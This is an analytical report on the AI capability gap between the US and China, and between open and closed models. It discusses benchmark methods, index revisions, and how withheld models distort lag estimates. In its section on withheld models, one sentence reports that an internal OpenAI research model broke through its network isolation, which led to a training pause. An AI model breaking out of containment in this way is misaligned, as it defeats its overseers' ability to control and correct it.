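| December 2024–June 2026 | yaroslavvb | Open and closed, Artificial Analysis | From 9.8 to 2.2, then 3.4 months | Measured only when a new model comes out |
| September 2025 | NIST | DeepSeek and US models, 19 benchmarks | Best US model solved over 20% more coding and hacking tasks | No lag in months |
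| November 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking and US models | Over 5.5 months on hacking and coding | Inferred from Opus 4's release date |
| March 2026 | Stanford AI Index | US and China, Arena | 2.7% | Arbitrary zero point |
| Spring 2026 | Lyptus Research | Open and closed, hacking | 5.7 months | One domain |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US frontier | About 8 months | No range in months |
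| January–May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed, ECI | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule | Depends on the rule for ties |
| June 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US frontier | About 6 months | Different domains from April |
| June 2026 | UK AISI | Open and closed, hacking | 4–7 months | One domain |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis | 1.2–1.6 months | Launch-day low |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, ECI | 4.4–5.3 months | Preliminary score |
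| July 2026 | scaling01 | China and Mythos Preview, forward-looking | About 9–11 months | Converted score, choice of trend line |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed frontier, hacking | 6–7 months | One domain |
| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | China and Western models | Up to 9 months | Forecast with no stated method |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed frontier | 93 days | Open-weight models only |

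### Open against closed, China against America

Several rows compare open models with closed ones instead of comparing countries. Epoch AI notes that the two gaps look similar, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

China's lag and the lag for open models differ when a Chinese developer keeps its best model closed. Qwen 3.6 Plus cut China's lag on the ECI to 4.4 months in March 2026, but the lag for open models stayed at 7.7 months because customers could use the new model only through Alibaba's service.

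The gaps for China and for open models also differ when the best open model comes from outside China. Meta's Llama models were the leading open models for much of 2023 and 2024, while Chinese developers were still trying to match GPT-4. This helps explain why Epoch AI's average gap is seven months for China (to the end of 2025) but only three months for open models (to October 2025). Some of the difference may come from the counting rule, which alone changed the 2026 average by two months. Since 2025 Chinese developers have made most of the best open models, so the two gaps are now closer in size than these long-run averages suggest.

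### Other countries

The same method works for France. Mistral Medium 3, released on 7 May 2025, has 134.88 points in Epoch AI's table. Scores within one point count as a tie, so an American model needed more than 135.88 points to count as better. The first was OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored 136.64 points and was released on 12 September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Mistral's model was 237 days, or 7.8 months, behind.

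China's lag on the same day was 4.6 months. Its best model, from Alibaba's Qwen3 series, scored 139.35 points, and the first American model clearly above that was o1, in December 2024. Mistral's lag was therefore about three months longer than China's. This figure is rough because the 90% interval for Medium 3 runs from 124.9 to 136.5. At the top of that interval, Mistral's lag would also be 4.6 months. At the bottom, Medium 3 would be weaker than the original GPT-4, which was by then more than two years old.

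The United Arab Emirates entered early with Falcon-40B, which the Technology Innovation Institute released in May 2023. The model scored 24 points below GPT-4, a bigger gap than any in the recent comparisons with China.

None of the estimates in the table gives a lag for Japan or South Korea. No lab from either country is on Artificial Analysis' September list of leading labs, which suggests that both trail the United States and China but doesn't show by how many months.

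### Is the gap narrowing?

The best way to look for a trend is to follow one scale over time. On the ECI, the lag fell sharply from 14 months in 2024. It was then roughly flat from November 2025 to July 2026, at between 4.4 and 5.7 months for each major Chinese release.

On the Artificial Analysis index, the gap narrowed from almost ten months at the end of 2024 to between one and two months in July 2026. In August, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both had 60 points and Claude Opus 5 had 63. The gap had widened again by November. The much larger gap in points came partly from the rebuilt index, but Raschka's estimate of three months is also longer than the July figures.

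The estimates fit one large fall in the gap followed by cycles better than they fit steady narrowing. The gap was small after R1's release in January 2025, larger later that year, small again in July 2026 and larger by the autumn. Two cycles are too few to show whether each low will be lower than the last, and the ECI shows little sign of such a trend so far.

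## Why do careful estimates disagree?

Estimates differ mostly because analysts choose different tests and combine the results in different ways. Some of these choices make the gap look smaller than it is, and others make it look larger.

### Public and private tests

Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports an analysis by Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, which found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are unpublished. Developers can train models on public test questions, on purpose or by accident, which may help explain the difference.

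The analysis uses nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, and sets thresholds on each, usually every five percentage points. It measures the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open model doing the same. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, so each of those counts as a gap of 4.3 months. There are about 110 such measurements. Few benchmarks have results for every important model, so Claude Opus 4.7 judged which crossings to trust. People overruled it in several cases, always to include a measurement.

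Several flaws probably make the gap on private tests look too big. Testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, one of the private tests, and the ARC-AGI puzzles have passed through developers' servers. Both would help closed models. The first model to pass a threshold has often had a lucky run, and closed models get more chances at one because most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones.

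The public and private benchmarks also cover different subjects. All three reasoning benchmarks are private, so some of the difference in results may come from what the tests cover. Only six of the 17 benchmarks had one independent tester running every model under comparable conditions. Still, the public and private sets share no tests and both show the gap growing after R1, so the trend is more believable than the exact number of months.

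### Training towards the test

Tveit Ihle told Hindustan Times that Chinese developers appear to "teach to the test", possibly unwittingly. They have a motive to score well, since a high place on a well-known index directly affects Z.ai's share price and helps it raise money, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026). *GLM-5.3* concludes that Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic do.

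A developer can also make its model look better by choosing which benchmarks to report. Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. scaling01 counted 24 tests of vision or agents in that list and none of hacking or long documents. Moonshot also left out FrontierMath, on which K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

Interconnects notes that many companies decide what training data to buy by looking at the benchmarks they are losing on, and it considers GLM-5.3's published scores genuine.

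CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro give this reply some support. On SWE-bench Verified, a public coding test, DeepSeek's model scored 74% and OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini scored 73%. On the private PortBench, both fell by about 30 points, to 44% and 41%. DeepSeek's score should have fallen further than OpenAI's if DeepSeek had trained towards the public test much more. GPT-5.5 lost only three points between the tests, so PortBench may just be better at separating strong models from weaker ones, whoever made them. But this is only one pair of models, and GPT-5.4 mini has no ARC-AGI-2 score because CAISI had technical problems with that run.

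### Self-reported scores

SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) compared 194 self-reported results with independent results for the same model on the same benchmark, and found that developers' own scores were too high by 5.0 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). The difference between American and Chinese developers was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). If the two groups overstated their scores equally, chance alone would produce a difference at least this big about 29% of the time. This result doesn't support the idea that Chinese developers' scores are uniquely unreliable, though it doesn't prove that the two groups are equally accurate.

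If both sides' scores are five points too high, the gap between them is still about right. But comparing a follower's launch-day score with an independent score for the leader would then make the gap look five points too small. By SPAR's count, the gap between the two countries' best models was between 1.4% and 6.8%, depending on the metric, so a five-point error could hide most of it.

A developer can honestly report a higher score than CAISI finds. CAISI tends to get lower scores than other testers on SWE-bench Verified, probably because it gives the model different instructions, runs it with different software and sets a different limit on tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond, a science test. The difference between DeepSeek's estimate of two months and CAISI's estimate of eight therefore seems to come mainly from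 the choice of tests.

### Running out of room at the top

The gap between two models' percentage scores shrinks as both approach 100%, even if the difference in their capability stays the same. Suppose one model's odds of solving any given task are three times another's. On a test where the weaker model solves 50% of the tasks, the stronger one solves 75%. On an easier test where the weaker model solves 97%, the stronger one solves 99%. The gap is 25 points on the first test and two on the second.

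The inverse of the logistic function undoes the compression of scores near 0% and 100% by replacing a score p with the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Scores of 50% and 75% become 0 and 1.1, and scores of 97% and 99% become 3.5 and 4.6, so both gaps become 1.1.

Measuring a gap in percentage points or in odds can make a large difference in real results. In CAISI's evaluations, GPT-5.5 scored 99% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 96% on SMT 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-2, they scored 79% and 46%. The gap in percentage points is eleven times as large on ARC-AGI-2, but the gap in odds is nearly the same on both tests. GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 4.1 times DeepSeek's on SMT 2025 and 4.4 times on ARC-AGI-2.

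The transformation can't add information that is missing from the test scores. A score reported as 99% could be anything from 98.5% to 99.5%, and because of that rounding alone, the ratio of 4.1 could be anywhere between 2.7 and 8.3. On another mathematics test GPT-5.5 scored 100%, for which the odds are infinite. The only real solution is a harder test, but models improve quickly on hard tests too. According to Stanford HAI (2026), frontier models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions written to be difficult for AI.

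A ceiling usually makes the gap look smaller because the leader reaches it first. But it doesn't explain all of the apparent catch-up. When scaling01 applied the transformation to the Artificial Analysis index, Moonshot and Z.ai still reached higher peak rates of improvement than the American developers.

### An index that changes underneath the models

Between August and the end of October 2026, GLM-5.3 fell from 60 points to 32 on the Artificial Analysis index because the tests changed. The top score fell from 63 to 58, although a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, held it by then. Scores from August therefore can't be compared directly with scores from November.

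The June weights from Artificial Analysis (2026), which still applied in August, cover nine evaluations. By November, according to its version history, Artificial Analysis had dropped five of them, worth 54% of the August weight, and replaced the other four with newer versions.

Even small revisions to tests or grading matter when models' scores are close. In August, Artificial Analysis changed the AI models that grade some of the answers and updated one test. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026), almost the whole gap between first and third place in July.

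Part of the October change was the removal of easy questions. CritPt v2 has 70 physics problems, but the index now leaves out 30 that seven frontier models had solved on every attempt. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 45%, a gap of 27 points. If both models could also solve all 30 easy problems, the gap on the full set would be about 15 points, even though the difference in their physics ability would be the same.

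Private tests now make up 60% of the index, but two new tests with public questions account for more than half of the wider, 12-point gap between Opus 5.5 and K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis gave Opus 5.5 68% and K3.1 Pro 37% on HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, which adds 3.1 points to the gap at a weight of 10%. The scores on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks, were 59% and 34%, which adds another 3.75 points at a weight of 15%. K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is also public. The use of new and difficult tests seems to affect the gap at least as much as the use of private ones.

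Rescoring older models on the new tests would solve the problem, but few have new scores. Only 15 of the 110 open models in Raschka's (2026) online gallery had a total under the new version on 2 November. Artificial Analysis has launched a separate Progress Index meant to stay on one continuous scale. In a December comparison, Raschka used it to estimate that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, whereas scaling01 got 37 to 49 days from the July version of the Intelligence Index. Some of the difference arises because Raschka starts counting from the release of a model's weights.

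### What the scores leave out

A model's score also depends on how much the tester is willing to spend. According to Artificial Analysis, Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its maximum effort setting, which costs $10.04 per task, and 35 at its lowest, which costs $0.98. K3.1 Pro scores 46, between the two. A ranking at maximum effort shows what models can do regardless of cost, and the order could be different on a tight budget.

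Chinese models often cost less to use but need more tokens for the same work. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, Kimi K3 wrote 120,000 tokens per task, up from 42,000 for Kimi K2.6, and took about two and a half times as long as Claude Fable 5. scaling01 argues that this makes the real gap bigger than the scores suggest, because a country with limited computing power can run fewer copies of a model that uses more tokens, though this may not matter to a customer who pays a low price per task.

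Differences in the range of tasks that models can handle are also easy to miss. Z.ai's flagship GLM models can't process images, and according to Interconnects, GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than the leading American models in other ways too. The measured gap can therefore be too small or too large, depending on the benchmark. A text-only model loses nothing on a coding benchmark, but 272 of HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions include images, and Artificial Analysis grades every model on all of them.

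Estimates also disagree because answering a well-defined question is different from doing a whole job. When the *Wall Street Journal* claimed in a headline that China had matched Anthropic in cybersecurity, the blogger thezvi objected in *WSJ Article Claiming China Has Matched Anthropic Is Obvious Nonsense* that finding a flaw is much easier once someone has pointed to the right piece of code. With that help, GLM-5.2 could find many of the same flaws as Mythos. According to thezvi, Mythos stands out because it searches without guidance and combines several flaws into a working attack. Tests that supply the guidance will make the two models look closer than they are.

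The analyst firm RedMonk found a similar pattern in its review of open models, covered in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* (2026). Kimi K3 came third on SWE-bench Verified but only tenth on the Vals Index, which is closer to practical work. RedMonk cares more about when a model becomes good enough to rely on. It thinks closed models reached that point in November 2025 and open ones in April 2026, or July at the latest, which would be a lag of five to eight months. RedMonk admits that "good enough" is a matter of judgment.

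### Is CAISI a fair judge?

CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is among the largest for any leading Chinese model in 2026, and there are reasons to be wary of it. CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which also administers the chip controls, and a large gap would help the government argue that its policy is working. Outsiders also can't check PortBench, a benchmark CAISI wrote, because CAISI keeps the tasks secret and had not published a detailed description when it released the results.

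Estimates also depend on how benchmarks are weighted. Because CAISI counts its five domains equally, half the total weight falls on three of the nine benchmarks: ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and a set of hacking challenges. DeepSeek's model did worst relative to GPT-5.5 on those same three.

The cost comparison is open to a different objection. CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% above. Comparing models of similar ability is reasonable, but excluding the expensive ones leaves little chance of finding that DeepSeek is dramatically cheaper. Artificial Analysis instead compared DeepSeek's model with the leading American ones and found that it cost $0.04 per task, against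 $0.99 for GPT-5.5, which scored 11 points higher. That comparison helps someone decide whether the best model is worth the money, while CAISI's is more useful for choosing between two mid-range models.

CAISI's approach removes the two easiest ways to skew the result. It uses tasks that developers haven't seen and so can't train on, and it committed to its set of benchmarks before it had the results, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It also ran the model on its own rented processors with DeepSeek's recommended settings, which avoids the hosting problem in Tveit Ihle's data. Tveit Ihle's private tests suggest a similar lag, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both analyses use ARC-AGI-2.

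Other evaluators besides CAISI also have an interest in the result. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks that put its own model two months behind. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated in September that they lag by 4.4 months. Its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. All three estimates lean toward their publishers' interests. The best protection against bias is to publish enough for others to repeat the work, and CAISI could publish more without revealing its questions.

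### Which estimate for which question?

The ECI and the Progress Index are the best guides to the gap's trend, because a bias that affects every year about equally distorts the measured size of the gap but not whether it is growing or shrinking. The Intelligence Index has little use beyond comparing models tested under the same version.

Private tests deserve the most weight in judging how well Chinese models handle unfamiliar work. The known flaws in these tests mostly exaggerate the gap, while those in public tests mostly understate it. The true gap for open models in the spring of 2026 was therefore probably around six to eight months, between Tveit Ihle's two ranges.

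Comparing models' hacking ability requires tests of hacking, preferably long ones in which the model has to work out the steps itself, like the UK institute's simulated networks. A company choosing a model will learn more from the cost per task and a trial on its own work than from an estimate of the gap in months. Launch-week estimates that rely on benchmarks the developer chose deserve the least weight, whatever the developer's country.

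## Do withheld models make the gap look smaller than it is?

Withheld models probably make the gap look smaller than it is, by around two months in 2026 and by more than three in the best-documented case. American developers seem to keep finished models in-house for longer than Chinese developers do, and comparisons based on public release dates leave that time out. The effect depends on the measure, since a withheld model distorts the score gap immediately but may not affect the backward-looking lag until much later.

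### The arithmetic of release delays

Suppose the leader reaches a certain level of ability internally on 1 January and the follower reaches it on 1 September. The development lag is eight months. If each waits a month before releasing its model, the public gets the two models on 1 February and 1 October, which are also eight months apart. If the leader waits four months instead, its model comes out on 1 May and the public lag is five months, although nobody has caught up. In general:

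public lag = development lag + follower's release delay − leader's release delay

The table applies the formula to invented numbers, in months.

| Case | Development lag | Follower's delay | Leader's delay | Public lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both release after a month | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| The leader waits longer | 8 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Both wait longer | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| The follower waits longer | 8 | 4 | 1 | 11 |

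A constant release delay by the leader makes the gap look smaller than it is, but doesn't make it appear to shrink. If the leader had always waited four months, the public lag would have been five months all along. Release delays can therefore explain a narrowing only if American developers wait longer than they used to, or Chinese developers wait less.

The delay in the formula is for a level of ability, which may differ from the delay for any one model. If a developer never releases a particular model but later sells another that is just as good, the delay ends when the second model comes out.

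### What Mythos Preview did to the July figures

Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the best-documented withheld model. Early signs in training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it set aside 24 hours for a safety review before letting staff use a model widely. Staff got an early version on 24 February, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. In tests, Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them without human help.

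The limited launch on 7 April was part of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that gave organisations that maintain important software access to the model for cybersecurity only. Anthropic's written safety policy did not require this restriction.

Leaving out a withheld model like Mythos Preview immediately makes the score gap look smaller. scaling01 converted Anthropic's published results for the model into an ECI score of 161, with a 90% range of 158 to 166. In mid-April, the best public model in Epoch AI's table was GPT-5.4 Pro, at 157.7, so the American frontier was perhaps three points higher than it looked. By July, Fable 5 was out with a score of 160, which reduced the difference to about one point. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis that month, but it would probably have been fourth if the ranking had included Mythos Preview.

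Including Mythos Preview hardly changes the backward-looking lag. K3 scored 155.5 on the ECI, far below Mythos Preview, but GPT-5.4 Pro had already passed K3's level on 5 March, a month before Mythos Preview came out. Counting Mythos Preview from its release therefore doesn't change the lag. Counting it from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff got the model, raises the short end of scaling01's range only from 4.4 months to 4.7, because that is nine days before 5 March.

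Counting Mythos Preview could have made a big difference to the lag on the Artificial Analysis index. The first American model to score above K3 there was Fable 5, which came out only 37 days before K3, a lag of 1.2 months. Judging by its ECI score, Mythos Preview would probably have beaten K3 too. If so, Anthropic had a better model than K3 142 days before K3 came out, and the lag was at least 4.7 months.

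The two indexes differ because K3 had overtaken every model that American developers released before Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index, but not on the ECI. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 had therefore reached a level that Anthropic had internally long before the public had access to it. A Chinese model will reach that level on the ECI once it passes GPT-5.5 Pro, the strongest public model before Fable 5 in Epoch AI's May scores.

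Forecasts also depend on the starting date. scaling01 forecasts that China will take 11 months to match Mythos Preview, but this becomes more than 12 months if the count starts when Anthropic's staff got the model.

### How long do American developers wait?

According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. They estimate a 114-day delay for Mythos, assuming Anthropic finished training it in mid-February and treating the release of Fable 5 as the end of the delay.

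These figures probably overstate release delays, because a model isn't ready on the day its training run ends. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck and Anders count GPT-4's delay of about seven months from the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict its data. After that, the developer still has to turn the model into a useful assistant and test it. The date when staff start using a model better indicates when it is ready, and by that measure the delay between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 was 105 days. That may still be slightly too long, because staff began with an early version.

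Since June 2026, Anthropic has released its top models in two forms. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5 has safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and hacking. Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September. The public version's scores should fairly reflect the model's ability in mathematics, but it may score badly on a hacking test because the safeguards stop it from answering. Public comparisons are therefore more likely to understate the American lead in hacking than in most other subjects.

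OpenAI has also moved toward limiting and delaying releases. In June it planned to give GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, The Information reported, at a time when the US government was intervening in releases. In August it slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Astra came out on 3 September, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). The slowdown was public by 14 August, so it lasted at least 20 days, but OpenAI hasn't said when Astra was ready. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it would at first limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

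A limited release doesn't always keep a model out of the rankings. Artificial Analysis tested and ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026 while only selected users had access to it.

Some models are never released. In August Anthropic described an internal "Model 2" that was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. The company had no plans to release it and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to sell. The improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also said its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered increases in ability, so even the company would struggle to express Model 2's lead in points.

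On 24 November, Axios published a report based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, both companies reportedly have unreleased models far more capable than their public ones, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

The sources are anonymous, but some of the models' achievements are public. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other mathematical results. These proofs show that the unreleased models are well ahead of the released ones in mathematics, but not how far ahead they are in other subjects or how long they have been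 ready.

Delays in training, unlike decisions to withhold a finished model, can shorten the development lag itself. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after an internal research model broke through its network isolation, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). Business Today reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining a recent model to improve security. If Chinese developers keep working during such a pause, they catch up a little.

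### Are the delays getting longer?

Recent release delays are not unusual compared with the longest delays of the past. Cloutier and colleagues cite the delay before GPT-4's release to argue that long waits for safety testing are not new. Buck and Anders give an even longer example: OpenAI had the project that led to o1, known as Q*, by November 2023 and released the first o1 model ten months later, in September 2024. Buck and Anders think competition then forced companies to release models sooner, and they expected delays to keep shrinking unless one company got far enough ahead to escape that pressure.

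They wrote that before Anthropic had released any Mythos-class model to the public. In late June, AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* still described Mythos as withheld for "4 months and counting". Delays for the strongest models therefore probably shortened after o1 and lengthened again in 2026, but this is based on a few famous models. Developers rarely publish when an ordinary model was ready, so outsiders can't calculate an average delay.

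Delays have also become easier to see, so some of the apparent increase in withheld models may just be an increase in disclosure. OpenAI kept o1 secret for all ten months, according to Buck and Anders, whereas Anthropic published detailed test results for Mythos Preview six weeks after staff got access to it. A California law, SB 53, now requires companies to report to the state every three months on the risks of models they use internally.

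Past delays also affect how the long-term fall in Epoch AI's public lag looks. Adding the seven-month delay for GPT-4 raises the peak from 14 months to 21, and adding the ten-month delay for o1 raises the low, when R1 came out, from about four months to about 14. Both adjustments are probably too large, since OpenAI was still working on the models for part of that time, and neither accounts for delays on the Chinese side. They still suggest that OpenAI's secrecy about o1 made the fall look steeper than it was, though it probably doesn't explain the whole fall.

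A short delay can also hide more progress than a longer one once did, because the frontier is now rising faster. In GPT-4's time it rose by about six ECI points a year, so a 218-day delay hid about 3.6 points. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a 114-day delay hides about 4.4 points.

### How withholding affects the real lag

Withholding a model may lengthen the real development lag, which the formula treats as independent of release delays. Anthropic's staff use Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, so an unreleased model can help build the next one. Rivals can't use it for their own research or train on its outputs.

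ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* considers a case where Chinese developers gain about six months of progress by learning from American models. If American companies then held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, and the gap between the two countries' public models might barely change.

In the second row of the table above, the leader's extra three months of delay cut the public lag from eight months to five. If the follower depends entirely on the leader's released models, its own progress will eventually slip by three months too, raising the development lag to 11 months and returning the public lag to eight. A new delay would therefore make the gap look smaller at first, but the effect would fade as followers ran short of new models to learn from. How quickly it fades depends on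 how much followers gain from the leader's models.

### What do Chinese developers hold back?

Chinese developers seem to release finished models much faster than American developers do. Interconnects estimates that Z.ai probably takes days, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months. Chinese developers can use the time they save to improve their benchmark scores, and Interconnects considers this the most important reason why they stay near the frontier. Among American developers, though, SpaceXAI is probably closer to the Chinese pace.

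Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimates of how far open models lag may be too low because leading closed developers don't always release their best models. ChinaTalk corrects for this by adding two months to Epoch AI's seven-month average for China. The two months are the writer's personal estimate, which seems reasonable given the 105-day delay for Mythos Preview, an unusually long one for 2026. The same correction would put Kimi K3 about 6.4 to 7.3 months behind on the ECI in July.

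Chinese developers sometimes delay releases too. Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3 only to subscribers to its coding service, with the weights due two weeks later. Z.ai said the model had become much better at finding and analysing software flaws, which could help attackers as well as defenders, so selected security partners would test it before wider release. Anthropic gave a similar reason for holding back Mythos Preview, but Z.ai's planned delay was far shorter and some paying customers had access from the start. The delay matters mainly for estimates like Raschka's, which count from the day the weights come out.

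Another delay at Z.ai probably has a different cause. According to Tom's Hardware, the company has reportedly delayed its releases because it has less access to advanced chips. If the shortage is slowing training, the models are late because they aren't finished, and the development lag is growing.

Customers can use closed Qwen models such as Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, and testers can score them, so these models are not withheld in this sense. One contributor to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* argues that more Chinese models may become closed because developers need revenue to pay for research.

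### Could China have a stronger model in secret?

If Chinese developers or the Chinese government are hiding strong models, the lag between public models could overstate the real gap rather than understate it. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios in June that China quite possibly had very good models in private. He called it arrogant to assume that American models are the best just because they are American (Axios, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*).

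Irene Zhang gives the fullest version of this argument in *China's Mythos Moment*. Nobody has a reliable estimate of China's computing power, because satellite images of a data centre don't show which chips are inside or how heavily they are used. China has also hidden strategic projects before. It kept its early nuclear and satellite programme highly classified, and it built industrial cities in remote regions to hide them from American and Soviet observers. Zhang thinks a model would be easier to hide than a factory.

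She put a 45% chance on the Chinese government keeping the country's first Mythos-level model for itself, while three colleagues put the chance between 10% and 20%. These forecasts are about a future model, and none of the four forecasters offers evidence that a secret one already exists.

Zhang admits that a secret project would be hard to staff. China has few star AI researchers, they know one another, and many have worked abroad. The project would probably have to take people from well-known companies, where colleagues would notice their absence. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China also lacks the advanced chips and the data to build a competitive frontier model.

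In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian regards the fear of a hidden Chinese advantage as mostly psychological, because Chinese models have consistently trailed in evaluations over the past year. This argument is weaker than the one from staffing, because evaluations of public models can't rule out a secret model.

The commercial argument is stronger. Z.ai and Moonshot need customers and investors, and a company that hid a much better model would lose money and prestige. A private developer is therefore unlikely to delay a release for long unless the government orders it.

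Some Chinese AI leaders believe that the hidden models are mostly American. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), spoke at a Beijing summit on 10 January (ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). Tang warned that the gap might be widening because the US has many unreleased models, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Tang would presumably know about any strong unreleased model at Z.ai, but not about a secret government project.

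Chinese executives may also have sounded pessimistic because they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's powerful H200 chips, one analyst suggested in Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026).

Current evidence suggests that the American side is withholding more. That could change if Beijing restricts releases. According to ChinaTalk, Reuters reported in July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Under such limits, foreign testers might have only older Chinese models to score, and China would appear to fall behind even if its developers were keeping pace.

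## Why might followers catch up by their own efforts?

A follower can stay within months of the leader without training on any rival's outputs, because ideas spread and the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Closing the gap completely is harder, since the leader benefits from most of the same advances. Since early 2025, Chinese developers seem to have kept pace with the frontier in this way without gaining much on it.

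### How ideas reach followers

The leaders now publish less than they used to. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*). Chinese developers publish more and build on one another's work. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, considers this sharing an immense advantage over Silicon Valley, where engineers trade secrets informally with friends at other companies. Open weights also help, because what researchers learn from experiments on one developer's model can improve other developers' next models. American and Chinese researchers used to run their experiments on Meta's Llama models and now mostly use Alibaba's Qwen.

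Researchers also take unpublished ideas with them when they change jobs, which probably favours the United States on balance. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But China has strong talent of its own. Interconnects attributes much of Z.ai's success to its close ties with Tsinghua University.

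Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough for followers to do it too. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built reasoning models within months, and Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic needed only about two weeks. But the result can fall short of the original. Academics who knew only the general design of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, built a rival called RoseTTAFold within seven months. It used about half the compute, but scored 80% on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%.

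Followers can also buy some of the material they need to train their models. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it through more post-training, in which a model practises tasks by trial and error. Many sources have told Interconnects that American data companies sell such tasks to Chinese developers, who may be buying many of the same ones as the American labs.

### The efficiency arithmetic

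Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, and the leader has k times as much compute as the follower, the follower can reach the leader's earlier level after

years = log k / log g

Suppose the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and the compute required falls threefold a year. After one year the follower needs a third of the original compute, and after two years a ninth. It needs a tenth after log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

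The threefold figure comes from research on pretraining alone, covering 2012 to 2023. More recent estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

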